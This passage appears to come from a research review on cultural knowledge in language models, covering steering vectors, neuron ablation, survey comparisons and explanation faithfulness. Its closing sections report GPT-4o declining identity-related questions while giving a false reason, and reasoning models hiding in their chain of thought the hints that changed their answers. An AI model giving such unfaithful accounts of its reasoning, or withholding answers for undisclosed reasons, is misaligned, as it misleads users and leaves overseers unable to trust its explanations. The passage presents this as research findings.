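where P is the probability of the answer given the prompt after the bar. The gap was 35 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion adjustable numbers, and 22 points for the 27-billion version. Meta's Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern, with 37 points for the small version and 20 for the large one. The gap may be smaller still in today's largest models, but this test did not include them.

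The first prompt in the formula both names the country and switches to English, so some of the 68-point gap that Aya 8B showed for Bengali could come from weak Bengali. Poor language skills can't explain everything, though, because adding "I live in the United States" to questions already in English raised Gemma 2 9B's share of American answers from 0.599 to 0.895. GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions when the prompt gave no country, which complicates its results in a different way. It is reasonable to decline to guess where a stranger lives, so these refusals aren't evidence of what the model knows.

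A country's name helped, and so did a single local word. The team put one word in front of the question, which for Turkey was "baklava", "Istanbul", "lira" or "nazar" (an amulet against the evil eye), and the gap fell sharply for every model and language. "Istanbul" could have given away the answer to the city questions, but "baklava" could not, so the model evidently had the knowledge and one word was enough to bring it out. A passing mention of baklava could therefore also make a model treat a user in Chicago as Turkish.

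### Activation patching

A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every word fragment. In activation patching, researchers run the model on one prompt, save the numbers at a chosen layer, and copy them into the same layer while the model processes a second prompt. If the answer to the second prompt changes, the copied numbers contained information that affects that answer.

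Veselovsky and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. They copied only the numbers for the last fragment of the prompt, from which the model predicts its answer. The second prompt was in English and said that a common name here is (1) George or (2) Sergey, to which the model would normally answer 1. The first prompt was the same question in Russian, with the options labelled A and B. The change of labels lets us distinguish three outcomes:

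- If the model still answers 1, the copied numbers had no lasting effect.
- If it answers B, they carried over the finished answer to the Russian prompt.
- If it answers 2, they changed which name the model prefers, but the model still used the labels in the English prompt.

Copying at an early layer gave the first outcome, and at a late layer the second. The third became much more likely at around layer 23 and faded by layer 30. When the first prompt named the country, the same layers mattered but the effect was stronger. This suggests that the prompt's language and a named country affect the answer at the same stage, and that language is the weaker cue.

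However, the two prompts offered the same two names, so the copied numbers might have represented "Russian" or just the name "Sergey". To tell these apart, the team needed to test numbers from one kind of question on another.

### Steering vectors

A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers add or subtract to change its output. Veselovsky and colleagues built theirs from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they named the country. If *h*ⱼ(*x*) is the list of numbers at layer *j* for the last fragment of prompt *x*, the vector is the difference between two averages:

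*v*ⱼ = mean of *h*ⱼ(*x*) over prompts with "I live in Turkey" − mean of *h*ⱼ(*x*) over the same prompts without it

While the model answers a new question that doesn't name the country, the researchers add a multiple of this vector:

new *h*ⱼ = *h*ⱼ + α*v*ⱼ

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the answers towards the United States. A vector built from English prompts also worked on questions in other languages. The most informative test used a vector built only from questions about people's names. The table gives the share of local answers.

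| Questions | Language alone | With the vector from names | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.607 | 0.748 | 0.909 |
| Cities | 0.426 | 0.667 | 1.000 |
| Food, drink, traditions and laws | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.786 |
| CulturalBench, an existing test of cultural knowledge | 0.752 | 0.769 | 0.860 |

On the city questions, the vector closed 42% of the gap between giving only the language and naming the country. The vector came from questions about names, which had nothing to do with cities, so it can't be a memorised answer. The model must have learned the link between Turkey and Istanbul in training.

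The vector transfers less broadly than this result suggests. The questions about names and cities both depend on where the user comes from, so a direction that represented "this user is Turkish" would help with both. On CulturalBench, which tests knowledge of practices, the same vector closed only 16% of the gap.

### Turkish, or just not American?

One of the two options was always American, so a vector could raise the score just by steering the model away from the American option. To check this, Veselovsky and colleagues gave the model five options, one from each culture, and used vectors built for each country. The share of correct answers rose from 0.285 to 0.526 for Turkey, from 0.286 to 0.542 for Russia and from 0.418 to 0.719 for Bangladesh. For France it rose only from 0.233 to 0.308, not far above the 0.25 that a model would get by ruling out the American option and guessing among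 the other four.

Even the larger gains could come from a vector that only removes the American option, because the questions were in the local language, which by itself favours the local option. If the model, when asked in Turkish, chose the American option 50% of the time and the Turkish one 28.5% of the time, such a vector would raise the Turkish share to 57%, slightly more than the real vector achieved.

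Better evidence comes from a few examples in which the prompt was in English, so its language could not have indicated the culture. When asked to describe a traditional dance, the model described the cancan with the French vector, the khorovod, a circle dance, with the Russian one, and the square dance with the American one. A direction that represented only "not American" would not produce such different answers, though the cancan is a very clichéd example of French dance. The Turkish vector gave the dabke, which the model itself placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine, and a Syrian dip when the prompt asked for a local recipe. The Bangladeshi vector gave Bharatanatyam, a dance from Tamil Nadu in southern India. These two vectors seem to have represented a region more than a country.

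The team also tested for clichés more systematically. Gemma 2 9B answered 24 open-ended requests, such as a story about a boy and his kite, and GPT-4o compared the results for stereotypes. In four of the five languages, it rated the steered texts less stereotyped than those written with the country named. In English, the steered texts scored 0.156 and the others 0.403, and in Turkish the scores were 0.103 and 0.222. French was the exception, at 0.267 and 0.192. Only the English scores differed by more than their two margins of error combined, so the advantage of steering is less certain than the four-out-of-five count suggests. Texts written with only the language as a cue scored almost zero, probably because they contained little about the culture.

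### Features for olives, tea and sanctions

A single neuron, meaning one of the numbers inside a layer, often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that redescribes a model's activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing. Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, used this method on 4,334 statements about 22 countries. They ranked each feature by its mutual information with the country:

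*I*(*A*; *C*) = Σ P(*a*, *c*) log [P(*a*, *c*) / (P(*a*)P(*c*))]

Here *a* is how active the feature is and *c* is the country. The result is zero if the feature's activity doesn't help in guessing the country.

Some of the selected features look like real knowledge of what countries have in common. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey share a feature for olives and olive oil, and a feature for tea is active for 18 of the 22 countries. Others look more like an outsider's view. One of the features most distinctive of Russia concerns sanctions and geopolitics, which reflects foreign news about Russia more than daily life there. GPT-4.1 wrote about half of the statements, so the features also partly reflect what that model presents as typical of a country.

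For each country, the team averaged the selected features, subtracted the average for the other countries, and turned the difference into a steering vector. Two language models judged the results. With Gemma 2 9B, steering without naming the country beat naming it in the prompt on faithfulness to the culture in 48% of comparisons and lost in 24%. It won 53% and lost 17% on the rarity of the cultural details. Vectors that held only clichés should have made the details more common. Steering also helped when the prompt already named the country, winning 55% of comparisons on faithfulness against the same prompt without steering.

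However, the comparison favours steering because, for each country, the team chose the weakest steering setting at which the steered texts scored higher for cultural fit than the texts from prompts that named the country. If they chose it using the same texts they later compared, some of the wins resulted from that choice. Steering alone also did worse than naming the country for Egypt (5 wins, 9 ties and 11 losses) and Israel (5 wins, 10 ties and 10 losses). When the prompt also named the country, steering did better for both.

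Both steering studies also use language models to identify a stereotype or a rare custom. A judge that learned the same clichés as the model it assesses may rate them as authentic detail. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether models can identify how widely a cultural norm applies, uses GPT-5.5 as a judge and acknowledges a similar risk of shared bias. Veselovsky and colleagues recommend a study with readers from the cultures themselves.

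### Switching off neurons

If some neurons hold cultural knowledge, switching them off should damage answers about culture and little else. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested this on six models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activity *n* by the rate at which the probability of the right answer changes with *n*:

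score = *n* × ∂P/∂*n*

Each neuron's score approximates how much the probability would fall if the neuron were set to zero. They subtracted the score each neuron got when shown only the answer options, without the question, to remove neurons that merely handle multiple choice. They also dropped neurons that mattered for reading-comprehension questions whose answer was a country's name but which required no cultural knowledge.

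Switching off a selected group of fewer than 1% of the neurons in Gemma 3 12B lowered its accuracy on questions about everyday life in 16 cultures from 64.2% to 37.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered it only to 63.6%. The researchers had identified the selected neurons using questions about food, work and sport, but accuracy fell on questions about education, family and holidays, so the neurons were not tied to particular answers. Accuracy on general common-sense questions fell much less in this model, from 79.7% to 75.1%. In Llama 3.1 8B it fell from 76.7% to 52.0%, so the neurons there clearly had other functions too.

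The team also found neurons that mattered mainly for one country. Switching off Mexico's neurons hurt answers about Mexico the most and answers about Spain the second most. The pattern was much less clear for etiquette questions, so these neurons may hold facts about a country more than its norms. Even the highest-scoring general neuron helped with only 29% of the questions, which fits a store of many separate facts better than a switch that turns on "cultural thinking".

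Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate culture from language. They looked for neurons active mostly for one language in Wikipedia articles, and neurons active mostly for one culture in a collection of idioms, survey statements, poems and similar texts. After they removed the language neurons from the culture group, 56.7% of the group remained on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off these "pure" culture neurons had 76.3% of the effect of switching off the whole group. They measured the effect by perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts the next word of a text, so the result doesn't show whether the model lost any facts.

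The separation may also be less clean than these figures suggest. Neurons that respond to German poems and idioms but not to German Wikipedia may be sensitive to informal or literary style rather than culture. When Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 12B, only 60 pure neurons remained for Danish and 80 for German. Switching off pure neurons hardly changed the model's perplexity or its answers to cultural questions. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the original culture neurons were really language neurons. Their replication was not exact, because they used an instruction-tuned version of the model and asked the cultural questions in English.

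The two teams also disagree about where the neurons are. Namazifard and Galke found them mainly in the upper layers, while Yamamoto and colleagues found them in the lower and middle ones. Studying features instead of single neurons may help resolve this. In *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Zou, Jiao and Hu argue that single neurons mix cultural knowledge with responses to particular words. They report features that stay the same across paraphrases and types of task.

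### Values that move together

Cultural sensitivity requires a model to treat one difference between groups without assuming all the others. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, found that steering vectors are poor at this. They used the two axes on which researchers often place countries in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival and security to self-expression. They built a vector for each axis from short dilemmas, without mentioning any country, and measured how far a push along one axis also moved the model along the other:

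*E* = |unintended shift| / |intended shift|

A value of 0 would mean the axes were independent. The averages were 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen, all with 3 or 4 billion parameters. So trying to make a model more secular also shifted it about three quarters as far towards self-expression, or the reverse.

Secular countries tend to score higher on self-expression, with a correlation of 0.474, so some of the unintended shift reflects real patterns across countries. But if the two axes have a similar spread, the correlation would account for an unintended shift only about half as large as the intended one. The two axes seem to be more closely linked in the models than they are across countries. A developer who wanted answers suited to a secular society that still puts security first could not get them from one such vector. Adding a detailed description of a country to the prompt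 reduced Llama's ratio to 0.53 but barely helped with Gemma.

### Names that a model recognises but doesn't produce

Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026), in *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, used mythology to test whether models lack cultural knowledge or have it but fail to use it. They tested 18 models with up to 35 billion parameters on 27 roles, such as the sun god, in ten traditions from Greek to Finnish. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to identify the tradition from a sentence containing a god's name and role. Its average accuracy was 0.79, where guessing would give 0.10. But when the models were asked in English to name the god for a given role and tradition, their accuracy was only 0.26.

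The team concludes that the models represent the cultures well but lose the information when they produce an answer. However, the two figures measure different abilities, and recognising that a name sounds Finnish is much easier than recalling the name of the Finnish forest spirit. The probe tested recognition, because its sentence already contained the name, and a classifier given only the spelling of the names reached 0.60.

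Multiple choice is the fairer comparison because the model has to connect a name with both the role and the tradition. The models averaged 0.67 when choosing among the ten figures who fill the same role. Gemma 4 31B chose correctly 95% of the time but produced the right name only 43% of the time, so it had many associations that it could not turn into an answer. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time, which means it was making names up by the test that Shanahan and colleagues proposed.

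Some of the knowledge was also easier to retrieve in one language than in another. The model scored 24 percentage points higher on questions about Greek gods in English than in modern Greek, but 7 points higher on questions about Chinese gods in Chinese than in English. When a name counted as known if the model produced it in either language, the model knew 36% more names than in the better language alone. Native speakers had not checked most of the translations, but bad translations can't explain why the model did better in Chinese than in English. So a model that can explain a custom only in Turkish may well have learned it but be unable to retrieve it in English.

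Better retrieval can't help where the knowledge is missing. In *Entangled in Representations*, Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) looked inside models for signs that they confuse less documented cultures with dominant ones. According to Chelombitko and colleagues, that study found the less documented cultures less prone to this confusion because the models contained less knowledge about them.

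## What models do when told where a person comes from

Naming a country in the prompt can bring out knowledge that a model would not otherwise use, such as the colour of Japanese pumpkins, but it can also bring out clichés about the country. Surveys help to tell the two apart because they record how people there answered.

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) asked ten models from the United States, Europe and China 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey. They used eleven languages, each paired with one country, and collected 332,640 answers between November 2024 and April 2025.

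They compared three kinds of prompt. The first asked the model, in the local language, to reply from the perspective of "a human", so that only the language pointed to a country. The second used the same language but specified a nationality, such as a Turkish person. The third also specified the nationality but was written in English. They also tried prompts with no perspective at all, but the models kept switching between answering as people and as machines. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI needs none.

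### Naming the country or changing the language

Changing the language shifted the models' answers about as much as naming a country did, but the shifts matched actual differences between people in those countries much less closely. The table shows the correlation between the models' answers and people's answers across the eleven countries, averaged over questions and models. A correlation of 1 means the models' answers rose and fell from country to country exactly in step with people's, and 0 means no relation.

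| Prompt | Hofstede's six dimensions | 23 World Values Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local language, "a human" | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Local language, country named | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| English, country named | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The models did best on individualism, where naming the country in English gave an average correlation of 0.78. With only the language as a cue, the average was 0.36, and the models varied widely. GPT-4o reached 0.79, while Mistral and Qwen had negative correlations. Hofstede's country scores are public, so a model could have achieved a high correlation for named countries by learning from textbooks that the Netherlands ranks high and China low, without learning anything else about how Dutch or Chinese people think.

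The question on religion shows most clearly how naming a country can help. On a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important), Indians rate the importance of religion in their lives at 1.56 on average. The models averaged 2.70 when asked in Hindi, and 1.27 when asked in English to reply as an Indian person. Across all eleven countries, the average error fell from 0.59 when language was the only cue to 0.21 when an English prompt named the country. This is the same explicit–implicit gap, measured here against survey answers. Some of the improvement may come from the models' better English, since naming the country in the local language reduced the error less.

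### The values that models fall back on

When the models were asked in English to reply as "a human", their answers to the 23 World Values Survey questions correlated at 0.82 with American averages and 0.81 with both Dutch and German averages. The correlation was 0.08 with Turkish averages and −0.03 with Indian averages. The prompt mentioned no country, so these answers show the models' default.

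Naming a country moved the models only part of the way from this default. When they replied in English as an Indian person, their answers still correlated at 0.72 with Americans' answers and only 0.20 with Indians'. Their answers as an Arab person matched those of Indians (0.57 versus 0.20), Turks (0.62 versus 0.32) and Iranians (0.67 versus 0.42) better than their answers as a member of each group did. One would expect this if the models mostly moved along a single line from liberal to religious and conservative, and moved far enough only for Arabs.

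Some answers were also far off in absolute terms. Asked how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10, Russians give it 2.60. The models' answers for Russia averaged 8.21 across the three kinds of prompt.

Under every kind of prompt, all ten models' answers were closest to those of Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. Japan is in this group because its survey averages resemble those of the other three. But ten of the 23 questions ask whether acts such as divorce, abortion or casual sex can be justified, and Rigouts Terryn and Bulté chose these ten because countries disagree about them so much. A model that is liberal about sex will look Dutch on this test even if its answers about work and politics are not especially Dutch. The result may therefore reflect the models' moral permissiveness more than their culture as a whole.

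Results are less uniform with a different questionnaire. *The American Ghost in the Machine* compared eight models with six countries on Hofstede's dimensions. Without a country in the prompt, five models were closest to the United States, but GPT-4 and the largest Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran. In the larger study of ten models, GPT-4 and a smaller Llama 3.1 leaned towards the same four countries as the other models, so the country a model resembles evidently depends on the questions.

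Still, in several other tests, models lean towards the values of north-western Europe and the English-speaking countries. *LLMs and Cultural Values* describes a 2024 study in which Tao and colleagues asked five GPT models ten World Values Survey questions in English. The answers most closely matched those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming a country worked better with newer models, though it sometimes made the match worse. *CCD-Bench* (2025) offered 17 models several responses to a dilemma, each valid in a different group of cultures. The models tended to choose the Nordic response, and the Germanic one often came second. But they often justified their choices by appealing to group solidarity, so a default can be Western without being individualist in every respect.

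### When naming the country makes answers worse

Only 25% of Japanese respondents put hard work among the five most important qualities to teach children, the lowest share in the eleven countries. The models chose it 51% of the time when asked in Japanese to reply as a human, and 73% of the time when asked in English to reply as a Japanese person. Naming the country moved the answers away from what Japanese people say and towards a familiar image of Japan. The models in *The American Ghost in the Machine* made a similar mistake when told to answer as people from Japan. Their answers gave less importance to keeping time free than Hofstede's scores for Japan imply, and were surprisingly strict about following company rules.

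Some free-text replies were cruder, like the more stereotyped stories Gemma wrote when the prompt named a country. Answering as a Dutch person, Gemini described its ideal job as leading bicycle tours past windmills, tulip fields and cheese factories. Llama began several of its answers as a Russian with "Comrade".

Naming a country can make a model's answers both more accurate and more stereotyped, so greater accuracy alone is weak evidence that the model understands the culture. If a model had learned only clichés, naming the country would make its answers more accurate on religion in India, where the cliché matches the survey results, and less accurate on hard work in Japan, where it doesn't. Questions on which a country's reputation and its survey results disagree are therefore far better tests of understanding than the others.

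*The American Ghost in the Machine* gave eight models a system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's question, that named one of six countries. It then measured each model's distance from that country by adding up the differences between their scores on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. Seven of the eight models moved closer overall to the countries they were told to represent. DeepSeek-V3.1's total distance, for example, fell from 1,037 to 792 points. The most surprising result was that when the prompt named France, the eight models' combined distance from France rose from 1,310 to 1,489 points. All eight also ended up closer to the United States than to France, by an average of 72 points.

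The way the scores are calculated may explain part of this. Each of Hofstede's formulas ends with a constant that shifts the whole score up or down, and the country scores were published without the constants used to calculate them. *The American Ghost in the Machine* used constants that put the midpoint at 50, and different constants would change every distance. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté avoided the problem by comparing only how scores rise and fall from one country to another.

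### Personal advice and local opinion

People more often ask a chatbot for advice than for answers to a values survey. Jeripity Venkata, who found only small effects of language across ten dilemmas, also compared the advice with local opinion. For each dilemma, he picked a World Values Survey question and converted the country's average answer to the five-point scale that the judging models used to score the advice. He then subtracted the converted average from the advice's score.

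By this measure, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than local opinion. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Only Japan had a gap in the other direction, at −0.43, which he attributed to old stereotypes of a hierarchical, group-minded Japan. Compared with the survey, the models were most individualist about whether a newly married woman should keep her career, and slightly more deferential about whether to challenge a manager.

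Most of the survey questions apparently don't measure what the study says they measure, which makes these figures much less important than they would otherwise be. The study uses question 71 for attitudes to authority, but that question is about confidence in the government, according to the World Values Survey (2024) documentation for the American data. It uses question 75 for gender roles, but the World Values Survey (2023) documentation for China shows that this question is about confidence in universities.

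The labels are wrong, and the numbers don't fit the topics either. In the survey averages that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté report, Germans (7.40 out of 10) and Americans (6.60) find divorce much easier to justify than Indians do (3.10). But in Jeripity Venkata's divorce figures, India (2.39) is slightly more individualist than Germany (2.35) or the United States (2.10). The obedience figures fail the same kind of check. Only religion, which he used for two of the ten dilemmas, has the right question number.

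Even the religion figures seem to be on the wrong scale. Japan's average of 3.26 out of 4 should convert to about 4.0 out of 5, but the study has 5.00. Values for other countries suggest that the study set the ends of its scale at the most and least religious countries instead of at the first and last answer options.

This undermines the result for Japan. Four of Japan's ten comparison figures are 5.00, two for divorce and two for religion. If we replace them with Japan's real averages on those subjects, the gap moves from −0.43 to about +0.05. Jeripity Venkata found that the reversal holds without the dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, but that check kept the inflated religion figures. The models' answers about hard work are better evidence that they stereotype Japan.

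Another problem with the figure for Nigeria is that in a third of the Nigerian cases the prompt was in English and named no country, so the model had no information indicating that the user was Nigerian.

The judging models were another possible source of error. Their instructions named the person's country, so they could have scored the same advice differently for a Nigerian and an American. An English prompt that doesn't mention a country is identical for both, which makes it possible to check. The resulting advice scored 4.17 when the judges were told the person was Nigerian and 4.23 when they were told the person was American. The label seems to have made little difference, at least for these two countries.

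Even with the right survey questions, a more basic problem would remain, because a survey average describes what people value in general, while advice depends on one person's circumstances. In one dilemma, a student is failing a degree he hates and has worked for years on something else. In another, a doctor has already recommended therapy to someone who feels a need for it. Many people who value family duty highly might still tell the student to leave the degree and the patient to see the therapist. They would be putting facts about the individual ahead of a generalisation, as a culturally sensitive answer should. For a fair comparison, people in Nigeria could write advice on the same dilemmas, and judges could score it alongside the models' advice without knowing who wrote which.

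The comparisons that don't use the survey are more reliable. Adding "I am from Nigeria" to an English prompt lowered the average individualism score from 4.17 to 3.78. When the prompt named the country in English, scores ranged from 3.05 for India to 4.40 for Germany. The models clearly adjust their advice to a stated country, but the study can't show whether they adjust it too much or too little.

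### What people say matters in their own culture

A model can get every fact about a country right and still emphasise things that matter little to people there. *Cultural Authenticity* (MacMurray van Liemt, Davani and colleagues, 2026) started from a survey that asked people in nine countries which artefacts, practices or other attributes of their culture they considered most important. A Gemini model sorted the replies into categories. Food made up 14% of the mentions in France but 1% in India, and communication made up 14% in South Korea but 2% in Mexico.

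The team then collected 425 descriptions of each country's culture from each of three models and sorted them in a similar way. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the emphasis in the descriptions matched local priorities less well the further a country was from the United States on an index of cultural distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no such trend. All three models made almost the same errors, with correlations above 0.97.

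MacMurray van Liemt and colleagues see this as a sign of systematic bias, but the method alone could produce much of the similarity. Survey respondents typically named a few things, while a model's long description can touch on nearly every category, and the team counted each category once per description. The models' mentions would then be spread fairly evenly whatever the country, but buildings and other physical places made up 45% of the respondents' mentions. Every model would underrepresent that category by a similar amount, so the models' errors would correlate strongly even if they had learned quite different things about the countries. Limiting the models to replies as short as the respondents' would remove this problem.

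The team also concludes that models neglect people's deeper social and value-based priorities. Yet values, norms and beliefs made up only 7% of what the respondents mentioned, and customs another 14%. This may be partly because the question they were asked mentioned artefacts first.

### Flattening

A model could match a country's average opinion and still misrepresent its people by giving everyone the same opinion. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) call this loss of variation flattening, and warn that models that replace human participants can harmfully misrepresent the groups they imitate. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, who cite them, attribute flattening to training that rewards the most probable output, so that minority views are lost.

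Minority views may be lost as much through temperature settings and preference training as through learning to predict text. A model that predicted text perfectly would give a view held by 30% of writers a probability of 30%, and would express it about that often at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the share would fall to about 16%, and at zero the view would disappear. Preference training can have a similar effect if raters consistently prefer one kind of answer.

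Researchers can measure flattening by comparing how much answers vary among people and among a model's replies on the same question for the same country:

*R* = variance of the model's answers / variance of people's answers

If *R* is 1, the model's answers vary as much as people's, and if *R* is 0, the model always gives the same answer. For a yes-or-no question, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who say yes. In the survey, 30% of Americans chose religious faith as one of the most important qualities to teach children, which gives a variance of 0.21. The ten models chose it about 0% of the time in the prompts for the United States, so *R* is roughly zero. They chose tolerance about 100% of the time, compared with 69% of Americans.

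The variances for all eleven qualities on the list add up to 2.41 for Americans and 1.08 for the models, so *R* is about 0.45. The models' figure pools ten different models, and a single model varies less. Across all the countries and questions, a model gave its most common answer in 87% of repeated runs. That share was almost the same whether or not the prompt named a country, so naming the country does not seem to cause the flattening.

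*R* cannot show whether models' answers vary in the same way as people's. For hard work in Japan, *R* is about 1.2, because 65% of the models' answers included it and a 65–35 split varies more than the 25–75 split among Japanese people. The models looked more diverse than Japanese people while getting the majority view wrong. *The American Ghost in the Machine* set the temperature to its maximum so that answers would vary as they do in a human population. But random word choice does not recreate the links between people's opinions, such as the tendency of devout people to disapprove of abortion more often. According to *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that models fail to preserve such links when they simulate survey respondents.

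However, a model may give identical answers even when it can estimate how much people disagree. Someone asked to reply as "an American person" might reasonably give the majority answer each time while knowing that many Americans disagree. Researchers could check this by asking the model what percentage of Americans would choose religious faith. An answer near 30% would show that the model could estimate the disagreement but had left it out of its earlier answers.

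### Whether to name the country

The best argument for naming a country in the prompt is that leaving it out does not make the answer neutral. When models were asked in Hindi to answer as "a human", their answers correlated at 0.67 with German averages and 0.25 with Indian ones. Someone in Delhi who asks how people generally feel about divorce may therefore get an answer that fits Germans better than Indians. For all eleven countries, prompts that named the country produced answers that matched its people better than prompts naming the other countries did on average. The gain in correlation averaged 0.16, compared with 0.08 for using the country's language alone, and prompts in Russian lowered the match with Russians.

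*The American Ghost in the Machine* recommends that developers name the culture in a system prompt, which takes almost no work and requires nothing from users. But the developer would have to guess each user's culture, perhaps from their location or language. The woman from Seoul who lives in Chicago might get answers based on either country's averages without knowing why. If she names the country herself, she can say whether she wants to know what Koreans generally think or what to say to her own parents.

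## Whether a cultural explanation gives the reason for the answer

Suppose a chatbot reads about a woman in China who has quarrelled with her husband, and answers that she felt shame because her culture prizes family honour. A reader could ask whether the culture does prize family honour, whether this particular woman cares what her relatives think, and whether this reasoning produced the model's answer.

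A survey could show whether people in China feel shame about such quarrels, and the woman could say whether she did. Neither would show why the model answered "shame". It might have chosen that word because the prompt mentioned China or because the story mentioned shouting, and then added family honour to its explanation because that is what people usually write about China.

### One quarrel, three nationalities

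*From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur et al., 2025) examines how a stated nationality changes the emotions that models predict. The study used 7,665 events from an older survey, in which people in 16 countries described times they had felt anger, fear, sadness, joy, disgust, guilt or shame. Four models, including Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-4o-mini, answered as a person of each of 110 nationalities and named the main emotion that person would feel, without explaining the choice. For example, Gemma 2 predicted that an American would feel anger after a big fight with their parents and that a Zambian would feel sadness.

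The models predicted shame more often for Asia-Pacific nationalities, and fear, joy and disappointment more often for African ones. They predicted embarrassment and regret more often for Western nationalities. The events were the same for every nationality, so the stated nationality must have caused these regional differences. Nearly all the differences were statistically significant, but with well over 100,000 answers per region, even a tiny difference would be.

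The survey contains almost equal numbers of events for each emotion, so it doesn't record how often people in any country feel ashamed and can't show whether the pattern for shame is true. But it can be used to measure how well models recognise shame. When people in China had described an event as shameful, models answering as Chinese people chose shame 34% of the time. The figure was 65% for Malawi and 20% for the United States.

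In a separate run of 2,000 examples, the team also asked for reasons. For one event, a "heated discussion with spouse concerning new house", Llama 3.2 answered as follows.

| Nationality | Emotion | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Shame | Failing to settle the matter together goes against harmony, respect for elders and Confucian family unity |
| Indian | Frustration | Family expectations make heated discussions common, but keeping the peace is paramount |
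| American | Anxiety | The argument might escalate or damage the relationship |

Kamruzzaman and colleagues found that the models' reasons tended to differ between countries in a familiar way. The models stressed social harmony, family expectations and the fear of dishonouring the group for China, India, Cuba and Malawi, and personal freedom, rights and individual well-being for the United States and Britain.

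The evidence for the second half of this contrast is weak. The American in the table worries about a relationship, not about freedom. The team also had a program group the reasons by their wording. One of the largest groups for China was about harmony and respect, and the largest for Malawi was about shame, community and elders. The ten largest groups for the United States covered topics such as public embarrassment, grief and broken trust, and none was about freedom or rights. The models seem to have used culture to explain Chinese and Malawian feelings, but explained American feelings with reasons that could apply to anyone. India was somewhere in between.

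Some of the reasons also fit the event badly. The Chinese answer cites respect for elders, although the quarrel is between husband and wife. The Indian answer describes heated discussions as normal and peace as most important. These reasons look like stock ideas about the two countries, but such ideas could still have led the model to its answers.

The study did not test whether a model's cultural explanation gives the actual reason for its answer. In the answers the study prints, the emotion comes before the explanation. Since a model writes one word at a time, an explanation that follows an answer can't have caused it, though it may still describe the cause correctly. Changing the nationality shows that the word "Chinese" affected the answer, but doesn't show whether the idea of harmony did. To test that, researchers would have to keep the nationality and add, for instance, that this couple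 enjoys arguing. The written justifications that Sun and Wang required with every answer have the same limitation.

### Changing one detail at a time

An explanation is faithful if the reason it states is what actually produced the answer. Researchers test this by changing a single cue and checking whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the cue.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 runs. Its explanations cited skills or character 85% of the time and age 62% of the time, but never gender. When the team swapped only the genders, the model chose the older candidate, now a woman, in 70% of runs. One explanation cited her life experience as a strength, although the candidate had the same experience when described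 as a man.

Their general method compares two numbers for each concept *C* in a question, such as the candidates' gender or age. The first is the concept's actual effect:

effect(*C*) = average of *D*(P(answer | question with *C* changed) ‖ P(answer | original question))

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. The other number is the share of explanations that present *C* as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these two numbers across all the concepts in the question. A score close to 1 means the model's explanations mostly cite the concepts that affected its answers, and a score below 0 means they mostly cite concepts that had little effect.

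One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was "generally incompetent". In its explanations, GPT-4o always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. It nearly always answered that the question could not be decided, and said this was because the story was ambiguous. Removing the men's wealth left the story just as ambiguous, but GPT-4o then often picked the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had made it hold back when a question mentions social identity. A model might likewise decline to judge a quarrel because the prompt mentions China, but say the reason is a lack of detail.

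Across 30 questions on race, gender and other social categories, the average scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The margins of error overlap so much that this ranking is unreliable.

### Hints in exam questions

Most research on faithfulness has used hints about the right answer instead of details about people. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who put misleading patterns or suggested answers into prompts. They found that these changed models' answers but were not mentioned in the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering.

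Chen and colleagues (2025) then tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer, for example by saying that a Stanford professor believed it. The models switched to the hinted answer in about 10,000 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

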